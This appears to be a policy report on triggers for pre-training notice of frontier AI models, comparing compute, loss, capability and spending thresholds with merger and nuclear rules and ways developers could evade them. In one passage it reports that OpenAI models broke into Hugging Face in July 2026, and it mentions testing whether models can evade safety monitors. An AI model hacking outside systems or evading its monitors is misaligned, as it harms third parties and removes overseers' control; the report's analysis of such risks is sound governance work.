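A merging company has a practical reason to report its plans, because it cannot lawfully own what it is buying until the waiting period ends. Its lenders and the other party also want assurance that the purchase will be lawful. The new owner must also use the business openly, so it can seldom hide the deal for long. Edwards was worried about delay but still arranged a purchase that it could present as too small to report.

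A state that hides an enrichment plant, by contrast, needs no permission from the IAEA to operate it, and declaring the plant would bring inspectors and perhaps an attack. Inspectors learn little about undeclared sites from declared ones, so they depend on satellite images, defectors and whatever foreign intelligence services share. Governments can withhold such information for their own reasons, as the United States and its allies did for some time with Fordow.

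An AI developer's incentive to report depends on what the law offers in return. If filing a notice brings only questions and the risk of a leak, an honest company will still file because the law requires it, but a secretive one has no reason to. Belfield suggests making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance, so that a developer would need the regulator's cooperation much as a merging company does. He also suggests barring chip exports to countries that lack certified rules for frontier AI. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers. Restricting access to chips would have less effect on a developer that already owns enough of them.

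### A draft treaty for training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, apply the nuclear safeguards approach to AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body comparable to the IAEA.

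| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| More than 10^22 and up to 10^24 operations | Report and written approval before the run starts |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Post-training of more than 10^23 operations | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The lower limit on post-training is mainly meant to stop developers from greatly improving models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

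The example model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, is 120 times the ban's threshold. Advance reporting would therefore apply only to much smaller models, and nobody could lawfully plan a frontier run. For a run in the middle band, the report would have to contain all the training code and data and an estimate of total compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could later order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities.

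The draft's signature requirement is closer to merger control than to Code 3.1, because the developer could not start without an answer. It would therefore not matter when the developer first decided on the run. But merger officials in the United States generally must go to court to block a deal, while under the draft an inspector from a rival power could stop a training run by withholding a signature.

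The draft also removes the need to prove what a developer intended, because unauthorised AI development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". States would have to declare runs by any company in their territory, so each government would still need a domestic law requiring companies to report to it first, and would face the same choice of trigger as lawmakers do now.

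To make secret runs harder, states would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in declared facilities open to inspection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 18 days, and a run of 10^24 operations would take five years. The limit on chips would therefore support the ban even without monitoring, but it would do much less to stop unreported runs just above 10^22 operations.

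Scher and colleagues acknowledge that earlier treaties show that such mechanisms are feasible, but not that they would work for AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider that record too weak for superintelligence, where a single failure could be fatal, so their draft provides for sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement did not exist in 2025, and propose starting with transparency measures.

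Better algorithms would gradually undermine the thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach the same level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained a little over four years from now with 10^22 operations, which needs no report, would be as capable as one trained with 10^24 operations today. The draft therefore lets the technical body lower the thresholds quickly and also restricts research into better training methods, which goes far beyond anything in merger control or the IAEA's reporting rules.

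## Capability thresholds for a model that cannot yet be tested

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to danger each year. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it is based on what a model can do, such as help a non-expert make a biological weapon. But developers measure capability by testing a finished model, so they cannot measure it while the model is still being planned.

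A law could apply a capability threshold before training by using a forecast of what the planned model will be able to do. It could also require a developer to report its next project if its latest model performed strongly on capability tests. A third option is to regulate how the company does its research, especially how much of the work AI performs. Proposals from autumn 2026 are relevant to all three options, but most of these proposals would limit development and would need adapting to serve as reporting duties.

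### Forecasting from pretraining loss

The best-understood forecast is of pretraining loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is an average over the tokens that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

If the model always gave the right token a probability of 40%, its loss would be 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers also use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

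Loss tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, so developers can fit a curve to small runs and extend it. A common form is:

loss = floor + A ÷ compute^b

The floor is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict, and developers estimate A and b from the small runs. Suppose the developer in the worked example trains three models before the board's vote, using 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, and their losses are 0.90, 0.82 and 0.756. If the floor is 0.50, the losses exceed it by 0.40, 0.32 and 0.256, so the excess shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. Extending the curve to the planned 1.2 × 10^26 operations gives a predicted loss of about 0.66. The three small runs together use less than 1% of the planned compute, and the company has the forecast in time for a notice in March.

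The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 rest largely on perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use it to compare their models and should build shared safety standards on it. He thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly when models get better at prediction. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). He would let developers cross a limit after reaching a milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

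A lawmaker could base a duty to report on the same figure, though Pachocki did not propose one. If the threshold were a forecast loss of 0.70, the example developer would have to give notice in March. The agency would then know that the model might have important new abilities, but not which ones. Pachocki writes that he does not know what they will be and that labs may not be testing for them today. Officials who wanted to prepare a test of whether the model could help with biological weapons would have little information to work from.

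A loss threshold could also go out of date quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A threshold set 0.1 below the best current model's loss would have lasted four and a half years at the old pace, but would last less than eight months at the new one.

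### Models with the same loss and different abilities

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, of Anthropic, replied with capability scores that show how much loss can miss. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
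|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 represents about a year and a half of progress, yet the two models have almost identical pretraining loss.

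Models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability, mostly because of post-training, which the loss does not capture. In reinforcement learning, one form of post-training, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

If a law had required notice for any planned model with a forecast loss below 0.89, OpenAI would have had to report GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable of the two. A threshold based on pretraining compute would probably have had the same result, since OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

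Kaplan concludes that loss usually gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Forecast loss is therefore more useful for triggering a report than for setting a limit. A very low forecast loss is a good reason to ask a developer for notice, and if the model turns out weaker than expected, the result is some unnecessary paperwork. But a high forecast loss should not exempt a developer from reporting, because the developer may be planning a lot of reinforcement learning.

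Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that many AI laws assumed more capable models would come from bigger pretraining runs. His concern was sound, since either pretraining or later training can now produce a large jump in capability. He also cited evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but the 2026 loss data are evidence against this.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies because each measures it on its own text and in its own units. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token even if the two companies' models predict the text equally well. If both models have a total loss of 1,000 on a passage that one company cuts into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. A regulator could instead require loss per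 character on a common text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could prepare such a text fairly easily.

A greater concern is that developers could manipulate perplexity scores. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once. Subtler changes, such as a new way of splitting text into tokens or a training objective other than predicting the next token, would be harder to judge because a developer might have good technical reasons for them.

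Larsen and colleagues also object that a limit on loss would let companies accumulate better training methods and use them all at once when the limit was lifted. A reporting duty avoids this problem because it does not stop anyone from training. More importantly for reporting, Larsen and colleagues suggest that existing pretrained models may already be good enough that post-training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. The most important project of the decade might then involve no new pretraining run, and a trigger based on forecast loss would never apply to it.

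Kaplan supports sharing loss data but, according to Faisal, would replace a single cap with three measures: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two need a trained model, but the third does not depend on the next model, so a company could report it while that model was still a plan.

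### The last model as a trigger for the next

A regulator could avoid forecasting by using test results from an existing model. For example, a law could require any developer whose latest model had reached a stated score to report its next project before training began. The developer would normally know the score by the time it planned the next model. California's SB 53 has a weak version of this, because a company stays a frontier developer after training one large enough model, but that status does not require it to announce the next one.

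A trigger based on an earlier model's test scores would miss a company's first frontier project. It would also give developers a reason to test half-heartedly to keep the scores low. Large labs overlap their projects, so the board may approve a new model before testing of the previous one is finished.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes a stronger rule linking one model to the next (Amodei, 2026). One of his five principles for federal legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to make future frontier models more capable until a waiting period had passed. He suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially.

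Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it covers any model that advances the frontier and that Amodei calls it an experiment that may grow longer. Staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure from investors and rivals.

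The length of the wait matters less if developers can choose when it starts. In the worked example, pretraining ends on 5 October 2027. If a 60-day wait starts then, it ends on 4 December, about when staff would start using the model anyway. If it starts only when post-training is finished, say on 1 December, it ends on 30 January 2028. A developer that kept adjusting the model could also argue about which version was "significantly" more capable than the last.

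A waiting period restricts the use of a model but does not itself require a report. However, an agency could hardly enforce the waiting period without knowing when each model's training ended and when the company began using it to develop a successor. If developers had to file those dates, the agency would learn that work on a new model was speeding up, perhaps before the board had approved a budget for it. This filing would come earlier than most of the notices considered so far, though it would contain no compute figure and might not name a project.

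Amodei's other principles come closer to requiring notice of a training run. As quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), they would require companies to complete a risk assessment "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". The three state laws require nothing comparable at the start of a particular run. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether companies must finish the assessment before the run begins or send it to an agency. Unless both are required, officials might still learn of the run late. However, Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training that presents an unacceptable risk. To use that power in time, the government would have to know that the training was planned.

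A further principle would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Officials can use test results to decide whether to block deployment, but to block training they would have to rely on a forecast or wait for tests on a partly trained model, so the rule would be subject to the problems of predicting capability.

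### Reporting how much of the research AI does

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has estimated how much delay these measures would cause. He assumes, generously, that companies would apply a 60-to-90-day wait to every small improvement in their models from January 2027. The forecasting model's median estimate is a delay of about two months in the full automation of AI research. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its researchers keep working in the meantime.

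Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain and thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is somewhat too low. But if they are even roughly right, officials can learn less about the pace of progress from the start of pretraining than from the research that goes on all year. This supports requiring reports on the research process as well as on large runs.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed its disclosure framework in October 2026, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. DiMolfetta describes the framework as a way to give the federal government a closer view of how AI helps build new models. A company could file a disclosure before deciding the size or design of its next model.

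It is hard to decide how much use of AI in research should trigger reporting. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic and other companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code or make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible. Every frontier developer already uses models in the first way, so a trigger based only on whether a company used AI in its research would always cover all of them.

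A trigger based on how much AI speeds up development might work better. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Constantin reports that Anthropic had also said that month that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A law that required reports once AI made progress 1.5 times as fast would already apply to Anthropic. But nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI, so the speedup is always an estimate, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could choose assumptions that kept the estimate low.

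Once a company had crossed such a threshold, it would probably stay above it. The trigger would therefore identify companies whose research needed watching but would not mark the start of any project. A law could also require quarterly reports on the share of research done by AI and the models the company expected to train next. The research figures would help officials judge how quickly those plans might change.

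### A threshold that developers may not see

The US government already uses a capability threshold for models that exist. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, provides for a voluntary review in which officials preview powerful new models before release. The threshold for this review is classified. Secrecy has some advantages, because a published threshold could reveal which abilities worry the government most and would let developers aim just below it.

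If a capability threshold is secret, a developer with a finished model can still offer it for review and let officials decide whether it qualifies. But if the same threshold triggered a duty to report planned models, a developer that had not been told the threshold could not know whether it had to file. A knowledge test like the one in the EU's AI Act would make little sense, because the developer could predict its model's abilities perfectly and still not know that they crossed the threshold.

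Fines for not reporting a model above a secret threshold would be especially hard to defend. American courts expect a law to give people fair notice of what it punishes, and a fined company would have a good argument that it received none. The voluntary review avoids this problem because a company can decline to take part without breaking any rule.

The government could show the threshold to a few of a developer's employees with security clearances, but they might be unable to explain to the research team why a design needed reporting. Officials could instead answer yes or no when a developer submitted a forecast, much as the Commerce Department tells individual exporters that they need a licence. Repeated answers would gradually reveal the threshold. If it were a single score between 130 and 150, five well-chosen forecasts would locate it to within a point.

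A simpler solution is to use a public threshold for reports and keep the classified one for decisions about review. A developer would report every planned training run above, say, 10^26 operations, along with its forecasts of the model's capabilities. Officials would compare the forecasts with the classified threshold and choose which models to prepare for. The developer would not have to guess where that threshold lies. The agency would receive more notices than it needed, but that seems acceptable if only a few companies train such models.

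The other recent White House initiative on frontier AI is the Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei credits it with advocating industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly an employee's access. Such an evaluator might see plans for a training run in the company's files, but a company can agree to host one without agreeing to notify the government of its plans.

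### Regulating companies instead of models

In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) deferred the question of whether to use a capability threshold. Its proposed duties would apply to developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework allows that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

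One advantage of this company test over those in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act bill is that either revenue or spending is enough. It would therefore cover a lab with rich investors and no sales, which the other tests for large developers miss. It also counts only revenue from AI, so a supermarket chain's grocery sales would not bring it under the test.

The framework would not give officials notice of a planned model. Developers would publish a risk report every six months covering the models they serve to customers and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. They would also publish test results when they released a significantly more capable model, and report serious incidents within 15 days. These duties all concern existing models. The security rules would apply earlier, because a covered developer would have to protect its whole development environment, including its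 training infrastructure, and give the agency details on request. An official could ask how a training cluster was protected before anyone used it for the next model.

The main attraction of regulating companies is that a duty on the company continues between models, so nobody has to decide when a plan began or whether a given run crosses a threshold. It also suits the way labs now work, post-training several versions of one pretrained model and using AI agents to run experiments all year. If the danger lies partly in stolen research or badly supervised agents, a rule triggered by a particular model may take effect too late. Companies are also easier to find than training runs, and they already keep audited accounts of their spending.

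Bommasani and colleagues' objection to general size tests also applies to Anthropic's spending test, because a company's finances are a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the run in the worked example, which takes about 83 million chip-hours, would cost about $167 million. A new company that rented the 100,000 chips for only those 35 days and kept its other research costs modest could train the model without reaching $1 billion. Renting the chips for a full year would cost about $1.75 billion and bring the company under the rules.

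Spending is also open to interpretation, since a company could record some of its research computing as the cost of serving customers. Defining spending by the accounting rules for research and development would make this harder, but only for companies with audited accounts. A large company that met the test would also owe the same general duties in a year when it planned nothing ambitious as in a year when it was preparing a record-breaking model.

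The agency would have to ask about specific plans to learn which kind of year it was. A law can use a company test to determine who must answer and a quarterly schedule to determine when. Forecasts of loss and capability would then be part of the answer instead of the trigger, so an uncertain forecast would do less harm. A developer that expected a score of 140 and got 149 would have predicted poorly, but it would still have filed its report before training.

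## One planned model under each trigger, and how each could be avoided

Depending on the trigger, officials could receive notice of the example model on the day the board approves it or eight weeks after pretraining ends. The table applies each trigger to the original plan of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, with approval on 1 March 2027 and pretraining from 1 September to 5 October. It assumes an American developer that intends to sell the model in the EU, is large enough to be covered by the state laws and the federal bill, and has never trained a frontier model. The rows labelled "adapted" apply a rule from another field to AI.

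| Trigger | Notice due | Relative to the start of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build (adapted from the modified nuclear code) | 1 March 2027 | 184 days before |
| 180 days before operation (adapted from the 1976 nuclear code) | 5 March 2027 | 180 days before |
| Knowledge under the EU's AI Act, dated from the board's vote | 15 March 2027 | 170 days before |
| Plan to train within six months (2024 US proposal) | 15 April 2027 | 139 days before |
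| Knowledge when training starts, with 60 days' notice (adapted from export control) | 3 July 2027 | 60 days before |
| 30-day waiting period (adapted from merger control) | 2 August 2027 | 30 days before |
| Start of training (New York and Illinois) | 1 September 2027, company details only | Same day |
| Start of training (California) | No notice, but the company's legal status changes on 1 September | None |
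| Crossing 10^25 operations under the EU's AI Act | 17 September 2027 | 16 days after |
| Start of training (FRONTIER Act bill) | 30 November 2027, registration only | 90 days after |
| Demonstrated intent (2023 executive order) | No fixed date | Depends on when the company shows its intent |
| Forecast capability | No date unless a law sets one | A forecast of pretraining loss exists by March |
| Materiality | No date without a separate duty to report | None |

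The two EU dates are 186 days apart, although both come from the same sentence of the AI Act. The later one falls on day 17 of a 35-day run. The Commission favours the earlier date in its guidelines, but no court has confirmed that date.

The date under the American proposal depends more on the calendar than on what anyone knew. Any board vote from 2 March to 15 April would have led to a notice on 15 April. A vote on 16 April would have moved the notice to 15 July, 48 days before training. The American notice would also have led to more information. If the bureau had sent its questions the day it received the April notice, the answers about security would have been due by 15 May, 109 days before the run. The EU would have heard a month earlier but would initially have received little more than a compute figure.

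### A more efficient design

If better algorithms let the team reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute, the run would need only 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the American threshold and twice the European one. The 2024 proposal would not have covered the run, and the run would not make a newcomer a frontier developer under the state laws. The EU's duty would still apply, but pretraining on the same chips would take less than six days. If notice were due two weeks after the run crossed 10^25, it would arrive 11 days after pretraining ended.

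A sixfold saving takes about 20 months at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite. After 28 months at that rate, the same model would also fall below the EU's threshold.

The strongest evidence that this has already happened is Anthropic's statement, published with Kaplan's article, that most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than 10^26 operations, including post-training. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and many used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, according to a passage that backslashN quotes.

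According to Anthropic's figures, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under California law, but the company is still a frontier developer if any of its models has crossed the threshold.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute on LessWrong, guesses in a reply to backslashN that the exceptions include Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. He also guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still cover the most ambitious run of the year but miss many strong models trained with less compute.

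His reply also illustrates how quickly the gap could close. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and training methods have since become about three times as efficient, a developer could now train an equally strong model with 10^26 operations, which would not *exceed* the threshold. These figures are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, at least three times what he now thinks likely for some of them. But Anthropic's own statement is enough to show that a model can advance the frontier without exceeding the American threshold.

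### Avoidance and ordinary progress

Nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests that the company chose the size of its models for legal reasons. A developer would have good commercial reasons to use less compute even without a reporting law. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the sixfold gain would cut the cost of the example run from $167 million to about $28 million.

One test for telling avoidance from progress is whether the developer would have made the same choice without the law. Dividing one training run between two companies adds contracts and coordination, so if it brings no technical or commercial benefit, avoidance is the likely explanation. Avoidance and progress need different remedies. A rule against artificial arrangements can cover the divided run, but the efficient model involves no such arrangement, so the law has to change what it measures.

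OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, so deliberate avoidance wasn't the problem here either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, thinks the governor should not have vetoed SB 1047. But SB 1047's duties before training would not have applied to the efficient version of the example model, which is below both the bill's compute threshold and its $100 million cost threshold.

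A month after the incident, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The proposal would make the monitoring duty start earlier, but in the example it would not apply before 1 September.

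The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes broader recommendations that the state published in November. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors. If the legislature adopted these ideas, outside testers could be in place when the example run started, and they would need some warning to prepare. But the recommendations, as the governor's office summarises them, do not include a duty to report a plan. A requirement for testing from the start of training would produce early notice only if the law also required the developer to appoint the testers beforehand.

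### Lower and adjustable thresholds

The simplest way to cover the efficient model is to lower the threshold. The American proposal would have covered it with a threshold of 10^25 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted about 20 models above that level at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10^26, so the lower threshold would cover more models but not an unmanageable number of developers.

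*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 instead, and notes that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary models. That is a fair reason to spare those models audits and risk assessments, but a weaker reason to drop a short notice. Anthropic's figures suggest that a threshold of 10^26 would leave the Commission without notice of many models at or near the frontier.

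A law could avoid this conflict by using a lower threshold for notices than for expensive duties. This fits the advice of Bommasani and colleagues that lawmakers should first decide what a threshold is for. They also advise lawmakers to provide ways to replace the measure itself, not only its value, as technology changes.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have given California a quick way to adjust its threshold, because the attorney general could have changed the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the department must advise on how to make the definition apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". That aim would support a lower threshold or a different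 measure if compute no longer identifies those developers.

The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even if the report recommends a lower threshold, the change may come too late for the example model, because an ordinary California law passed during 2027 normally takes effect on 1 January 2028, almost three months after pretraining ends.

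An automatic formula would be faster. If a law had set the threshold at 10^26 in 2025 and divided it by three each year, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027, low enough to cover the efficient version of the example, and about 1.2 × 10^24 in 2029. The law would cover small developers whose models were no more dangerous than before if algorithms improved more slowly than the formula assumed, and it would miss strong models if algorithms improved faster.

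The threshold could also be defined as a fraction of the largest known run, but this would adjust only for growing compute, not for gains in efficiency. If the largest run took 1.5 × 10^27 operations, a threshold of one-tenth would be 1.5 × 10^26, and even the original example, at 1.2 × 10^26, would fall below it.

An early draft of SB 1047 tried to account for efficiency directly. As Pistillo and Villalobos record, the May 2024 text covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This would cover the efficient version of the example, because its capability has not changed. But a developer would have had to compare its planned model with a hypothetical one, because no known model had crossed 10^26 operations by the end of that year.

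The standard would also have covered smaller training runs each year. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model matching the 2024 standard would need about 3.7 × 10^24 operations in 2027 and 1.4 × 10^23 in 2030. At $2 per chip-hour, and with the same chips, those runs would cost about $5 million and $190,000. Testing for a fixed level of capability makes sense if that level is dangerous in itself, but it would be a poor way to identify frontier models.

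Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending thresholds instead of a compute threshold. It covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The efficient version of the example model costs $28 million, so an established developer would still be covered. A newcomer might not be, because both thresholds count only money already spent, and on 1 March it has only a budget. A version of the bill for planned models would have to count money that the board has approved.

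### An optional second stage

Now suppose the board approves pretraining of 0.9 × 10^26 operations, with the option of another 0.2 × 10^26 for post-training if early results are good. The total would be either 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26. The EU's duty applies in both cases, but only the larger total exceeds the American threshold.

The 2024 proposal left cases like this unclear. In California, a company that has not decided to use the option does not clearly intend to exceed 10^26. A newcomer would probably become a frontier developer only when it chose the extra training, perhaps in November. Waiting to decide need not be avoidance, since a sensible team looks at results before spending more. However, a company that had already decided on the second stage could still describe it as optional.

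Under a "more likely than not" standard, the duty to report would depend on the research team's own estimate of the odds, and the same team would have to prepare the report. A better rule would count the largest total the board has authorised. The developer would report 1.1 × 10^26 in March and explain that part of it was conditional. Merger control's ban on "up to" notices need not apply, because this notice grants no permission.

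A company could avoid a trigger based on authorised compute by having its board authorise one stage at a time. If the board approves only 0.9 × 10^26 in March and does not yet approve post-training, the company does not have to give notice before pretraining. The law would need a second deadline before any later stage that would take the total over the threshold. Notice would then arrive in the autumn, before the extra training but after most of the work. If the company really had not decided on the extra training earlier, it probably could not have truthfully reported it any sooner.

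For the 2023 executive order, Pistillo and Villalobos instead recommended counting fine-tuning only if it uses more than 15% of the pretraining compute. They calculated that fine-tuning improves a language model's pretraining performance by about 2% once it uses 14.4% of that compute. The optional stage in the example is about 22% of pretraining, so it would count. A stage of 0.12 × 10^26 would be only 13%, so it would not count, even though it would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26.

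Their proposal also reflects the evidence available in early 2025. In the fine-tuned models they plotted, fine-tuning used less than a tenth of the training compute. They also described a general view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's abilities without greatly increasing them. The gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same pretraining loss, is hard to reconcile with that view. Counting all post-training compute, as the EU and California do, now looks simpler and better supported.

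### Work divided between runs or companies

A developer could split the example project into two runs of 0.6 × 10^26 operations, with the second continuing from the weights the first produced. If each run is counted separately, neither exceeds 10^26. Cumulative counting prevents this by adding up all the training that went into the final weights. The developer's motive also doesn't matter, because the total is the same whether it paused to avoid a report or to fix a fault.

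The drawback is that the whole total also counts toward every later version. Once the example model exists, even a few hours of fine-tuning produces another model trained with more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If each version needed its own notice, an agency could receive dozens about one project. Requiring a new notice only after a minimum amount of new work would prevent this. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. The EU's one-third threshold for modified models has a similar effect. A developer could then avoid notice by making several smaller changes one after another, so the law would have to add those together as well.

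Companies could avoid California's definition of a frontier developer by dividing the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.6 × 10^26 operations and another trains it further with the same amount. The result is a frontier model, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer, because each has used only 60% of the threshold amount. The law's revenue test includes affiliates, but its compute test does not mention them.

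The gap exists because the law covers only developers that use the threshold amount of compute themselves, a requirement that also protects start-ups that lightly adapt someone else's open model. A fix should keep that protection. The law could add together the compute of affiliates and of companies that train a model under a common agreement. This would cover two subsidiaries of one group but still exclude an independent start-up that downloads an open model. The EU rules handle the example better because the first company's run exceeds 10^25 FLOP and the second company uses as much compute as the original training run, far above the one-third threshold.

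An anti-avoidance rule like the one in merger control would help with arrangements that a drafter had not foreseen. It would let officials treat a divided project as one if the companies had split it to escape the duty. But it would do little about a developer that trains a smaller model. A run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations is below 10^26 even if the team chose the figure with the law in mind, just as a deal priced slightly under the merger threshold is still under it. If many runs fell just below the compute threshold, the sensible response would be to lower it or add another measure.

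Cloud companies could provide a further check. Ansari, in the paper on hardware, describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the warning came at half of 10^26, a customer that split the example run equally among three providers would use 0.4 × 10^26 with each and set off no warning. To detect this, providers would have to combine their figures, which would require a common way to identify customers and some protection for commercial secrets. The warnings would also come during the run. To give notice beforehand, providers would have to count reserved chip-hours as well as used ones.

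### Building on an existing model

A new project may also start with capabilities that someone else has already developed, as in distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar forms of reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, and they recommend accounting for this reduction when applying a threshold.

If officials multiplied the new model's compute by ten, a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would count as 2 × 10^26 and require notice. But ten is the upper end of the estimate. A weak model that gained almost nothing from reuse would also have its compute multiplied by ten, so its developer would have to report at a tenth of the compute that requires notice from other developers. The Commission's guidelines instead left the parent model's training out of the count. Under either method, officials can misjudge what the new model will be able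 to do. Asking the developer to name the parent model would give officials better information, but only after some other trigger had required a report.

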